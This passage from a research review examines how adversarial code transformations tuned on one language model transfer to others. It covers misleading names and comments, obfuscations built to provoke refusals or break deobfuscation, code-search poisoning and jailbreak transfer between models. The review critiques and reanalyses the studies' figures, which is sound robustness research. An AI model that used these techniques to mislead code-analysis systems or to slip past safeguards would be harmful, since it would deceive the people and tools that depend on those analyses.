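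A drop is harder to interpret. CodeAstra's vulnerability to text in `#ifdef` blocks is at least 42.6%, the rate for the borrowed string, even though the string tuned on CodeAstra itself reached only 16.6%. The borrowed string obeyed the same rules about permitted characters, so a perfect search on CodeAstra would have found it or one at least as good. The lower figure is therefore a shortfall in the search and not evidence that the model resists such text. The search may have stopped at a poor solution, or found a string that suited the ten functions used in the search and few others.

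Sun and colleagues tracked the error on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B during tuning to see whether the search got stuck. With variable names, the error fell steadily from a peak of 2.89 to about 1.3. With comments, it jumped to 7.12, dropped, and then hovered between 4.62 and 4.75. They did not report the same measurement for `#ifdef` blocks or for a search on CodeAstra, so these results support their explanation only indirectly.

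Comments tuned on this source model transferred far better than names did, at 92% compared with 27% on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 79% compared with 5% on CodeAstra. If the original searches went the same way as the tracked ones, the comment search got stuck but still produced the more transferable text. That would make how well a search converges on the source model a poor guide to how well its result transfers, an implication the paper does not discuss.

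When placed above the function, the comment tuned on Llama succeeded 42.0% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the comment tuned on another model. Moving the Llama-tuned comment to the end of the function raised its success rate to 74.9%. The apparent advantage of the comment from another model may therefore depend on placement, and its cause remains unsettled.

### Larger source models

Searching for a variable name directly on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B took about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so attackers and testers often prefer to tune on a smaller source model. Sun and colleagues tested how small the source model can be by tuning names on three smaller members of the same family and trying them on the 32B model.

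| Source model | Success on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B itself | 92.6% |

Names from the two smallest sources did no better than random names, which succeeded at least 7% of the time on every model in that control. The researchers infer that a source needs a certain capacity before its text transfers, but the results are equally consistent with a gradual rise, because they tried no source between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and reported only one run for each. Even the 14B source achieved less than a third of what direct tuning did.

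### Tuning on three models at once

Tuning on several models is one way to avoid fitting the quirks of a single model. *Acoda*, a method for protecting code from analysis by AI, uses DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and CodeGemma as source models, each with about 7 billion parameters and from a different developer. For each program, a genetic algorithm builds a combination of three transformations from a set of eight. Some of the eight are meant to make a model refuse to analyze the code, for example by adding alarming comments or dead code that resembles an attack. Others are meant to mislead the model about what the code does or cut its answer short.

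The models had to deobfuscate the altered program, which means rewriting it in a clear form. *Acoda* gives a combination full marks when a model refuses and no marks when the model explains the program in words. If the model returns code, the marks depend mainly on syntax errors and failed tests. The algorithm then averages the marks over the three models and breeds new combinations from the best ones.

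The researchers tested the result on 100 Python programs and compared it with random combinations of the same eight transformations. They define attack success as the refusal rate plus the rate at which the rewritten code fails its tests, which differs from the usual measure. They also do not exclude programs that a model would have failed on anyway. Each cell gives the random figure first and the tuned figure second.

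| Source model | Refusals | Failed tests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 26% → 70% | 54% → 25% | 80% → 95% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21% → 84% | 51% → 14% | 73% → 98% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0% → 0% | 62% → 50% | 62% → 50% |

Tuning beat random selection on two models but did worse than random selection on CodeGemma. All of the gain came from refusals. The search rewarded refusals, and CodeGemma never refused, so the search favoured combinations that had little effect on CodeGemma, and every program in the final set contained the alarming comments. Averaging over three source models evidently doesn't guarantee that the result works on each of them, let alone on a fourth.

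The refusals are a serious problem for a test of understanding, because a model that refuses has reacted to a warning and may or may not be able to follow the code. Counting only failed tests, the tuned programs caused fewer failures than the random ones on all three models. This slightly understates the effect of tuning, because a program that a model refuses can't fail its tests. If the refusal and failure rates are both shares of the same 100 programs, DeepSeek-Coder failed on 73% of the random programs it attempted and 83% of the tuned ones, and CodeLlama's rate rose from 65% to 88%. But CodeLlama attempted only 16 of the tuned programs, and they may not have been typical.

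*Acoda* then tried the tuned programs on seven other models. The attack success rate was about 70% for Gemma 3 (12B), over 60% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16B), and typically between 40% and 60% for larger models such as Llama 3.3 (70B). GPT-4o refused in over 40% of cases. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the smallest of the seven, had a notably lower attack success rate than GPT-4o. It often returned the altered program almost unchanged, and these outputs counted as successful deobfuscation because the program still worked and passed the tests.

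The researchers conclude that newer versions of the source models remain just as vulnerable. Their figures support this only for the Gemma series, where the rate rose from 50% on CodeGemma to about 70% on Gemma 3, which refused often. The rate fell from 95% on DeepSeek-Coder to somewhere above 60% on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and from 98% on CodeLlama to at most about 60% on Llama 3.3. The researchers attribute the low rates on the largest models to size, which is plausible, but the newer models also differ in training and safety measures.

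Only three of the seven models, GPT-4o and two from the Qwen series, have no tie to the developers of the source models. Another, a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1, is a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's, so it belongs to both families. A more basic limitation is that the researchers did not run the random combinations on any of the seven. On the source models, random combinations reached 62% to 80%, which equals or exceeds most of the tuned results on the other models. The transformations clearly disrupt many models, but the experiment can't show that tuning made them more disruptive to models other than the three source models.

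### Code search

*Vulnerable Code Search*, from August 2026, includes a comparison on models that played no part in tuning. A code-search model turns a query and each piece of code into vectors, then ranks the code by how similar each piece's vector is to the query's. To make irrelevant code look like an answer, the researchers tuned its variable and function names on CodeT5+ (110 million parameters) or OASIS (1.5 billion). They tested the names on both of these models and on two others, Nomic-embed-code and the closed Voyage-code-3.

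The study reports gains in similarity rather than a conventional attack success rate. The figures below come from 10,000 pairs of queries and Python snippets, on a scale where identical vectors score 100. Some models spread their scores more widely than others, so the last column gives the average difference in score between right and wrong answers before the attack.

| Tested on | Gain, names tuned on CodeT5+ | Gain, names tuned on OASIS | Usual difference between right and wrong code |
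|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 38.9 | 23.2 | 33.6 |
| OASIS | 18.2 | 13.7 | 21.4 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.3 | 28.4 | 39.8 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 27.1 | 19.0 | 33.6 |

Names tuned on CodeT5+ worked better than names tuned on OASIS on every model, including OASIS itself, so this is another case where text tuned on a different model worked better than text tuned on the target. OASIS uses the same tokeniser as Voyage-code-3 and nearly the same one as Nomic-embed-code, while CodeT5+ uses a different and much smaller one. If transfer depended mainly on a shared tokeniser, names tuned on OASIS should have worked better on those two models, but they worked worse.

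Dividing each gain by the figure in the last column puts the models on a common scale. Names tuned on CodeT5+ then gain 1.16 on CodeT5+ and 0.81 to 0.99 on the other three models, a moderate overfitting gap. Names tuned on OASIS gain 0.64 on OASIS and 0.57 to 0.71 on the others, so they show no clear gap.

The attack chooses names by following the source model's gradient and by favouring words close in meaning to those in the query. *Vulnerable Code Search* tested each method separately. On the source model, CodeT5+, gradients alone and query words alone each raised similarity by 30.9 points. On the target model, Nomic-embed-code, gradients alone raised it by 22.7 points and query words alone by 35.4. The names that relied less on the source model transferred better, even though both methods did equally well on CodeT5+.

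The method that uses only query words is the study's nearest equivalent to an untuned control, although it still uses CodeT5+ to measure closeness. Adding the gradient raised the gain by 8.0 points on CodeT5+ and 3.9 points on Nomic-embed-code, so about half of the improvement from gradients carried over to Nomic-embed-code, or about two fifths after adjusting for the models' different scales.

The researchers also tried the altered code on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. Each had to read a description and pick the matching function from a set of candidates, two of which contained names tuned on CodeT5+. Averaged over five programming languages, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 77.0% on GPT-5.4-mini and from 95.0% to 78.0% on Gemini-3.1-Pro. When the names used query words alone, accuracy fell to about 84% on both models. Much of the drop therefore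 came from giving wrong answers plausible names, which requires little knowledge of any particular model. Tuning the names with gradients from a 110-million-parameter model lowered accuracy by another 6 or 7 points. The comparison does not include random names, so some of that extra drop may have come from making the names stranger.

The strength of the attack affects whether overfitting shows up. In one test, *Vulnerable Code Search* altered 10% of the wrong answers to every query. It scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 100 if the right answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. The score fell by 72 points on CodeT5+ and by 75 to 78 points on the other three models, leaving all four below 10. Scores that low left little room for the models to differ, so the test could not show whether the attack was overfitted to one of them.

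A milder test added 20 altered snippets to a shared collection of 500, one aimed at each of 20 queries. The score fell by 38 points on CodeT5+, 12 on OASIS and 14 on Nomic-embed-code. The researchers had made 50 candidates for each query and kept the one that CodeT5+, the source model, rated highest, so some of its larger drop comes from that selection. A test suite that breaks every model can hide overfitting that a weaker version would reveal.

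### Obfuscation developed against Claude

Tuning does not require gradients or a formal search. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes a one-week project in April 2026 in which engineers had AI write new obfuscations, test them and improve them in a loop. Their stated target was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They had first given Opus a small password-checking program, compiled with various transformations from Tigress, an academic obfuscator. Opus recovered the password in 8 of 20 versions, and in none of those with the heaviest combinations. The engineers had chosen these combinations in advance, so fixed transformations alone could already defeat the model.

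It is unclear whether Elastic Security Labs tried the new obfuscations on a second model. Its engineers draw general conclusions about language models, saying their defences worked because of limited context windows (how much text a model can take in at once), caps on spending, and models' tendency to take shortcuts. Every model has a context window, so a defence that fills it could plausibly work on other models. But the amount of code needed would differ between models, so a version tuned on Opus 4.6 might be too small or needlessly large for another.

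A transformation's effect might not even last within the Claude family. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* describes similar tests of code protection, mostly with Opus 4.6 and later with Opus 5. During the tests, Anthropic raised the maximum context window from 200,000 tokens to 1 million.

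## Fixed transformations across families and sizes

An overfitting gap can appear simply because one model family is easier to fool than another. To rule this out, a tester needs to know how much the families differ on fixed transformations, which were not tuned on either family.

Most of the evidence comes from two studies. In December 2025, Li and colleagues tested models on vulnerability detection and found that the same fixed transformation could help one model and halve another's score. In February 2026, Honarvar and colleagues from Imperial College London and the UK AI Security Institute tested models on security challenges and found that most performed alike.

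### Obfuscation that helps as well as hurts

Li and colleagues collected 565 files with known security flaws: 210 in Python, 143 in C, 128 in Solidity (a language for programs that run on blockchains) and 84 in C++. They rewrote the files with 19 obfuscation techniques, combined into 12 sets, and gave the originals and the rewrites to 15 models from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI groups. The newest were DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. A model succeeded if it named the right type of flaw, even if it also reported flaws that were not there.

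The 12 sets, 15 models and 565 files give 101,700 comparisons between a model's answer on an original file and its answer on a rewritten version. The rates that Li and colleagues report for each language imply that the model lost a correct detection in about 8.7% of these comparisons and gained one in about 7.1%. Nearly one result in six changed, but overall accuracy hardly moved because the losses and gains were close in number.

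Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes helps because it removes misleading surface cues. Another possibility is that models report more flaws when code looks strange. Every file in the test contained a flaw, so a model that reports flaws more often has more chances to name the right one and is never penalized for false alarms on clean files. Qwen2.5-32B's results fit this explanation. It reported some flaw in 32% of the original C++ files and in more than half of them after almost every transformation. Its rate of naming the right flaw rose from 12% to between 13% and 20%.

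### A gap without any tuning

The table below covers nine of the models, with at least one from each group. It gives the percentage of the 143 C files in which each model named the right flaw, before and after three of the transformations. The renaming replaced every name with a meaningless string.

| Model | Original | Renamed | Comments removed | Virtualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
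| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 8 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 7 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 8 | 15 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 15 | 22 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 24 | 35 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 7 | 11 | 3 |

Renaming lowered GPT-4o's score by 9 points and raised Qwen2.5-32B's by 7. If someone had tuned the names on GPT-4o and held out Qwen, this 16-point difference would have looked like overfitting to OpenAI's models. But nobody chose the names for their effect on any model, although GPT-4o wrote the rewrites. Chance probably widened the difference, since these are the two most extreme results among nine models and each point represents only one or two files.

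The Qwen group alone covers nearly as wide a range. Renaming lowered the score of the smallest R1-distilled Qwen by 6 points and raised that of Qwen2.5-32B by 7. A tester who used only one of these models to represent Qwen would conclude either that renaming hurts Qwen models about as much as it hurts GPT-4o or that it helps them.

One remedy is to run a fixed version of the same transformation on the same models and programs, then subtract:

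excess gap = gap with tuned text − gap with fixed text.

If random names already produce a 16-point gap between two models and tuned names produce a 20-point gap, only 4 points can be attributed to overfitting. This subtraction is less reliable when one of the models already fails on nearly everything, because tuning can't make its score much worse.

### Where models agree

Virtualisation was the most effective attack in Li and colleagues' test. It replaces a program with instructions for an invented machine and an interpreter that runs them, so a reader has to understand the interpreter before the instructions make sense. None of the nine models in the table named the right flaw in more than 6% of the virtualised C files. Across C and C++, the researchers put virtualisation's attack success rate at about 80%. The next most effective technique, mixing two programming languages in one program,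 had a rate of about 75%.

Virtualisation did much less harm in Solidity than in C. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 83% to 80%, DeepSeek-R1 from 78% to 74%, and o3-mini from 89% to 76%. The Solidity programs were far shorter, averaging 35 lines compared with 256 for C. They also contained 9 types of flaw, compared with 119 for C, which makes the right type easier to name. Virtualisation therefore removed about 94% of DeepSeek-V3's detections in C and 4% in Solidity. A tester who compared two families on different programs could easily mistake an effect of the programs for a difference between the models.

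Honarvar and colleagues tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from November 2025, and DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.1 from December 2025. Each model worked as an agent that could run commands and write its own scripts. The models' results were most similar on the easiest and hardest tasks. Three of the 16 challenges only required running a supplied script, and nearly every model solved them in all 24 versions. Most models failed most of the other challenges after the third-party obfuscator had compressed the code and encrypted its text. The overall solve rate for that obfuscator was 28.4%, but this includes the three easy challenges. If the models solved those every time, they solved only about 12% of the other 13.

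The models differed most on the combined insertions, which some handled well and others did not. Inserted by themselves, loops lowered the solve rate by 9.5 points, functions by 3.7, conditionals by 2.9 and comments by 1.0, or about 17 points in total. All four together lowered it by 34 points, even though the tool kept the amount of inserted code close to that of a single kind. Renaming also had a larger effect in combination, lowering the solve rate by 0.7 points on the original challenges and by a further 8.3 points when added to the combined insertions. A suite that applied only one transformation at a time would have missed most of the difficulty and most of the differences between models.

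The choice of challenges could have favoured models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but there is little sign of this in the results. Honarvar and colleagues started with 38 Python challenges, kept only those that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could reliably solve, and then dropped several more for technical reasons. Later models from these two developers might do better on challenges that their predecessors had already solved. However, models from all developers solved nearly all the original challenges, and GPT-5.1 in its default setting came twelfth out of 13 configurations.

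That ranking is based on how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen version of a challenge, with ties counting as half a win. Gemini 3 Pro led with 60.4%, and Mistral's Magistral came last with 39.5%. The other 11 configurations scored between 46.4% and 56.1%. Setting GPT-5.1 to reason at greater length raised its score from 46.4% to 52.4%, while the same change lowered Gemini's from 60.4% to 56.1%. GPT-5.1's six-point gain is larger than the difference between DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3 Max, so a tester who compares families also has to hold the settings constant.

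Chance differences in how an agent approaches the task add further variation. In two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at the same obfuscated challenge, the model soon identified the compression and wrote a script to decompress the code. One script worked, and the model solved the challenge. The other had a syntax error, and the model tried several other approaches before writing a correct script, by which time it had used most of its token allowance. The study's five attempts per version will average out only some of this variation.

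### Differences between families and within them

Li and colleagues rank DeepSeek as the least stable family and Qwen as the most stable, but then contradict this by describing Qwen as especially susceptible to obfuscation.

Whichever is right, a ranking by the number of lost detections is unfair to models that detect more to begin with. Their comparison of programming languages has the same problem. They describe Solidity as the most sensitive language because models lost a detection in 10.7% of all Solidity comparisons, the highest of the four rates. But the models had also detected far more of the original flaws in Solidity. Dividing the losses by the detections available to lose gives an approximate attack success rate:

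| Language | Flaws detected in original files | Detections lost, share of all comparisons | Approximate attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | 18% |
| Python | 17% | 7.5% | 44% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | 48% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | 58% |

Solidity moves from the most sensitive language to the least. The same correction matters when comparing model families. Averaged over all the files, the two DeepSeek models detected about 36% of the original flaws and the six Qwen-based models about 21%. If both groups lost the same fraction of their detections, each DeepSeek model would lose about 75% more detections than the average Qwen-based model. Counting lost detections could therefore make DeepSeek look like the least stable family even if its models were no easier to fool.

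Other tasks show more clearly how much models vary within a family. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* tested seven models on translating programs into Python from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript. The newest were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Coder-30B. The researchers applied five kinds of obfuscation to 164 short problems and ran each translation to check that it worked. Four were fixed: two kinds of renaming, inserting dead code, and removing comments and spacing. The fifth, CodeCipher, learns its changes from a model, so the results below are not only for fixed transformations.

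| Model | Correct on plain code | Correct on obfuscated code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% | −8.2 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8% | 15.2% | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% | −12.2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 53.9% | 67.2% | +13.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% | −3.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% | −2.9 |

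The largest loss and the largest gain both belong to Qwen-based models with 14 billion parameters.

Families can also respond almost identically. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, tested two Qwen and two DeepSeek models, all from 2024 or earlier. They gave each model Java programs from two benchmarks, HumanEval-X and CruxEval-X, and asked whether a statement about each program's output was true. The obfuscated programs had new names, dead code, flattened control flow or extra layers of function calls. They ran every rewrite against the original tests and kept only those that behaved the same. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers before and after obfuscation.

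| Model | HumanEval-X | CruxEval-X |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5 → 64.0 | 83.1 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.6 → 85.3 | 92.1 → 86.5 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 77.7 → 68.3 | 79.0 → 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.3 → 80.2 | 91.6 → 81.1 |

On average, the Qwen models lost 9.8 points and the DeepSeek models 10.5. The smaller Qwen model lost 12.1 points and the larger one 7.5, a much bigger gap than the one between the two families.

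These results make it risky to treat one model as representative of its family. Testing several models from each family would show whether a gap between families exceeds the ordinary variation within them. Li and colleagues included six Qwen-based models, enough for a rough estimate of that variation, but only two from DeepSeek.

### Coding agents

Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, which combine a model with software that lets it search and edit code. The agents were GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5-Codex, the newest models in the study. The researchers gave them 40 of the files, taking from each of the four collections the five on which the original 15 models had lost the most detections and the five on which those models had gained the most.

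The agents detected more flaws than most of the models, and they seldom lost a detection on the files chosen for large losses. Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers chose those files. They picked files on which the 15 models had done badly after obfuscation, so those models were bound to look fragile there, while the agents' results were not used in the selection. This is also a form of overfitting, but the researchers fitted the choice of programs to the models, rather than fitting the transformations to them. A fair comparison would use files picked at random or for their effect on models outside the comparison.

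The agents still had trouble with some transformations that defeated ordinary models. Codex found the flaw in all five of the original Solidity files chosen for large losses, but in only two after the researchers rewrote parts of the programs in assembly, a low-level language. Virtualisation also caused more losses than usual in C and C++.

The researchers also tested Copilot with DeepSeek-V3 in place of GPT-5. On the five Python files chosen for large losses, it did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 alone, and both did better than Copilot with GPT-5. The weakness in Python therefore seems to come from GPT-5 rather than Copilot's software, though five files are weak evidence. If this holds more widely, testers should classify agents by the model they run rather than the company that sells them.

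### Model size

The evidence from fixed transformations is mixed on whether larger models resist better. *Acoda* attributes the weaker effect of its tuned programs on the largest targets to model size.

Li and colleagues report that models below about 8 billion parameters lose detections much more often than larger ones, and that growth beyond that point brings little further benefit. But in summarizing the same results, they write that models with 8 billion parameters or more are often less stable than smaller ones. The only models known to have fewer than 8 billion parameters are Qwen2.5-7B and the R1-distilled Qwen of the same size. The next two, at 8 billion, are both based on Llama. Any difference between the 7-billion and 8-billion models could therefore be due to size or to model family, and these results cannot show which.

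Comparing models within the Qwen group avoids that problem but shows no consistent effect of model size. Averaged over all 12 sets of transformations, Qwen2.5-7B's detection rate on the C files fell from 8% to 6%, while Qwen2.5-32B's rose from 8% to 13%. Among the R1-distilled versions, the 7B model's rate fell from 8% to 5% and the 32B model's from 18% to about 10%. The larger model was more robust in the first pair, but both models in the second pair lost a large share of their detections.

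A model's accuracy on the original code may predict its robustness better than its size does. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* concludes that capability matters most, and that the programming language and type of obfuscation matter less. The two models that did best on plain code, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-Coder-30B, still got about 90% right on obfuscated code. CodeLlama-70B has ten times as many parameters as CodeLlama-7B but translated far fewer plain programs correctly, and its accuracy dropped little under obfuscation mostly because it was already low. Similarly, in the ranking by Honarvar and colleagues, MiniMax M2.1, with 229 billion parameters, scored 46.5%, close to the 48.4% of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion.

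How researchers measure the loss also affects the comparison. In the true-or-false test by Rong and colleagues, the two DeepSeek models lost about the same number of points. But if true and false statements were equally common, guessing would score 50%, and only the margin above that would reflect understanding. On that assumption, DeepSeek-6.7B lost 34% to 42% of its margin under obfuscation, depending on the benchmark, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost about 25%. For the Qwen models, the loss was 35% to 47% at 7 billion parameters and 13% to 21% at 14 billion. In both families, the model with higher accuracy on the original code lost a smaller share of its margin.

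The clearest evidence in the other direction comes from *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* by Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), who trained seven models to identify which of 198 programmers had written a solution on LeetCode, a website for programming practice. GPT-4o then rewrote the solutions in 28 ways, such as changing the style of variable names or turning one kind of loop into another. They kept the rewrites that passed both LeetCode's tests and a separate program's check for the intended change. The last column of the table counts only solutions that the first six models had all attributed correctly.

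| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on originals | Attack success rate | Attack success rate, shared solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 60% | 17.8% | 13.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 66% | 17.9% | 11.8% |
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 66% | 15.7% | 11.0% |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 66% | 16.6% | 11.2% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 68% | 25.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 74% | 28.7% | 19.2% |
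| Code Llama | 7 billion | 69% | 56.6% | – |

The four smallest models were the hardest to fool, and the order held when all the models were tested on the same solutions. The high rate at which Code Llama was fooled is weak evidence about size, because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, lacking the memory to train the whole model. The four smallest models are also closely related. The two versions of ContraBERT are CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with extra training on rewritten code, which would help them resist these transformations. As in Li and colleagues' results, the effects of size and family are hard to separate.

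Dipongkor and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in which features of the code each model relies on. They estimated how much each kind of feature, such as comments, names or operators, contributed to a model's answer. The small models relied on many kinds, while the larger ones relied mainly on a few. A transformation that changes one kind of feature would then leave a small model with others to use. This explanation is plausible for removing comments, which affects 3 of the 14 kinds of feature in their analysis, but less plausible for the typical transformation in their test, which affected 11 and so left few unchanged.

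A simpler explanation lies in the task itself. Rewriting a program can preserve its output while changing the evidence of who wrote it. Names, comments and layout are legitimate clues to authorship, so a model that has learned more of them will be more accurate on the original programs and have more accuracy to lose when those clues change. DeepSeek-Coder was the most accurate of the seven models and the easiest to fool among those that the researchers trained fully. Its result is therefore weak evidence on whether larger models are worse at working out what code does.

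The study also compared fixed and tuned renaming on the five smallest models. GPT-4o's renamings, written without using any model's answers, fooled them 18% to 25% of the time. ALERT, the attack that searches for damaging names, fooled them 67% to 80% of the time. ALERT searched separately on each model, so its rates don't measure transfer between models.

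## Why some transformations carry over and others do not

A tuned transformation transfers when the weakness it exploits also exists in the target model. Some possible causes, such as training on the same public code, are common to most models, while others, such as the tokeniser, differ between families. Few studies have tested these causes directly on code. Much of the theory comes from image classifiers, and much of the evidence on language models comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

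### Useful but brittle features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model fail) exploit real patterns in the training data. The paper calls a feature useful if it correlates with the right answer, and robust if it still does after an adversary has made the worst change allowed. A useful but non-robust feature helps a model on ordinary inputs but misleads it when an adversary alters them. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a change that exploits them should fool both.

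To test this, the researchers made barely visible changes to images that caused a standard classifier to put each one in a randomly chosen wrong class. They labelled the altered images with those classes and trained a new classifier on them. Although the training set looked mislabelled to a person, the new classifier got 63.3% of ordinary test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% by guessing. The changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images. In a further test with five network designs, the designs that learned most from such a set were also fooled most often by the source model's adversarial examples.

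Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues mention a set that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer, and a new model could not learn to classify well from it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights. A search on a single model could find these bugs as well as examples that do fit the account, and only the examples that fit should transfer.

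The definitions apply easily to code because they depend on which changes the adversary may make. A name like `total` is a useful feature because it suggests that the code computes a sum, but it is non-robust if the adversary may rename variables. The evidence carries over less easily, because variable names cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can.

### Three conditions for transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much a change tuned on one model should harm another. For a small change of size *ε*, the increase in the target's error is approximately

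increase = *ε* × *S* × *R*.

*S* is the size of the target's gradient, which measures how sharply its error responds to changes in the input. *R* measures how closely the two models' gradients align, using the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 if the same change raises both models' errors fastest, and 0 if their gradients are perpendicular.

By this formula, an overfitting gap of zero can be misleading, because the transformation may still fit the source model better than the target. Suppose *R* is 0.5. If the two models are equally sensitive, the transformation harms the target half as much as the source. If the target is twice as sensitive, the transformation harms both equally and the gap is zero.

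The remaining condition is that retraining the source model on a different sample of data would not greatly change its errors. Otherwise, the search is likely to find something peculiar to one training run. Simpler models vary less in this way, so Demontis and colleagues expect them to be better sources. They tested the theory on tasks that included recognising handwritten digits and detecting Android malware.

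Support for this advice from results on code is mixed. The smallest Qwen models were poor sources of variable names, but in code search the small CodeT5+ was a better source than the much larger OASIS. Neither result is a fair test of the advice, because Demontis and colleagues varied how closely a given type of model could fit its training data, not its number of parameters, and they warn against comparing complexity across types.

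### Overlapping training data

If models share weaknesses because they share training data, rewrites that are rare in public code should hurt the performance of most models. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) provides some evidence. It tested nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder series on fixing, summarising and translating Java and Python programs. It used 24 fixed rewrites: 6 changed the naming style, and 18 added spaces that do not affect how the program runs.

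Rarity alone appears to be a poor guide to how much a rewrite harms accuracy. Putting a space inside empty parentheses lowered accuracy in Java by 1.1 points on average, one of the larger drops. A GitHub search found this form about 195,000 times in Java, compared with 144 million times for the usual form. But a space between a closing parenthesis and a full stop was even rarer relative to its usual form, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. A space between a full stop and the name after it was far more common, appearing 16% as often as its usual form, yet it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. These averages partly reflect how many programs each rewrite affected.

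Models trained on the same data can also learn the same biases. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes a search for triggers, pieces of text that make a model fail when added to any input. The triggers it found exposed biases in a widely used dataset of sentence pairs. Other models trained on that dataset would probably learn them too, and the paper notes that universal attacks often transfer between models.

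*Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) reported that edits exploiting familiar code patterns transferred between OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0. Overlapping training data is a plausible reason, but the three companies don't publish their training sets, so outsiders can't measure the overlap.

### Names and comments

Models that rely on names and comments should all be vulnerable to text that describes the code plausibly but wrongly. Text that is merely strange should transfer less well, because it doesn't lead different models to the same wrong answer. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, names built from the query's words transferred better than names chosen by gradient, which fits this prediction.

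This mechanism's strength should depend on the task. Names carry more information about what code is for than about what it outputs, so misleading names should transfer best in tasks such as summarising and searching code. They should transfer worst when a model can run the program to check what it does. The agents that Honarvar and colleagues tested could run code, and renaming barely affected them. But the new names were random, so the result doesn't show how the agents would handle names chosen to deceive.

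### Similar internal representations

A language model converts its input into lists of numbers, called representations, before it produces an answer. If two models represent the same inputs in similar ways, a prompt that exploits a flaw in one model's representations may exploit the same flaw in the other's.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They first gave every model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the 100 prompts that the model represented most similarly to each one. Two models counted as similar if these sets of neighbours overlapped. They then tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model and measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another.

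No pair of models with very similar representations showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity may therefore be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The transfer measure captures whether the same prompts work on both models. It can be high even if the prompts succeed much more often on one of them, so a high value does not rule out an overfitting gap.

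Angell and colleagues also made models more similar by training one on another's answers to harmless requests. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Gemma model's answers raised the overlap from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks tuned on the trained model transferred better than those tuned on the original. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the training may also have changed other things about the model, such as the style of its answers.

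Models can also behave alike while representing inputs differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two networks that give identical answers to every input, but one's internal representation is a randomly rotated version of the other's. Any change to the input harms both equally, but a change made directly to the first network's representation usually has little effect in the second. If the representation contains *H* numbers, the size of the effect that carries over averages about √(2/(π*H*)) of the original, or roughly 1% when *H* is 4,096.

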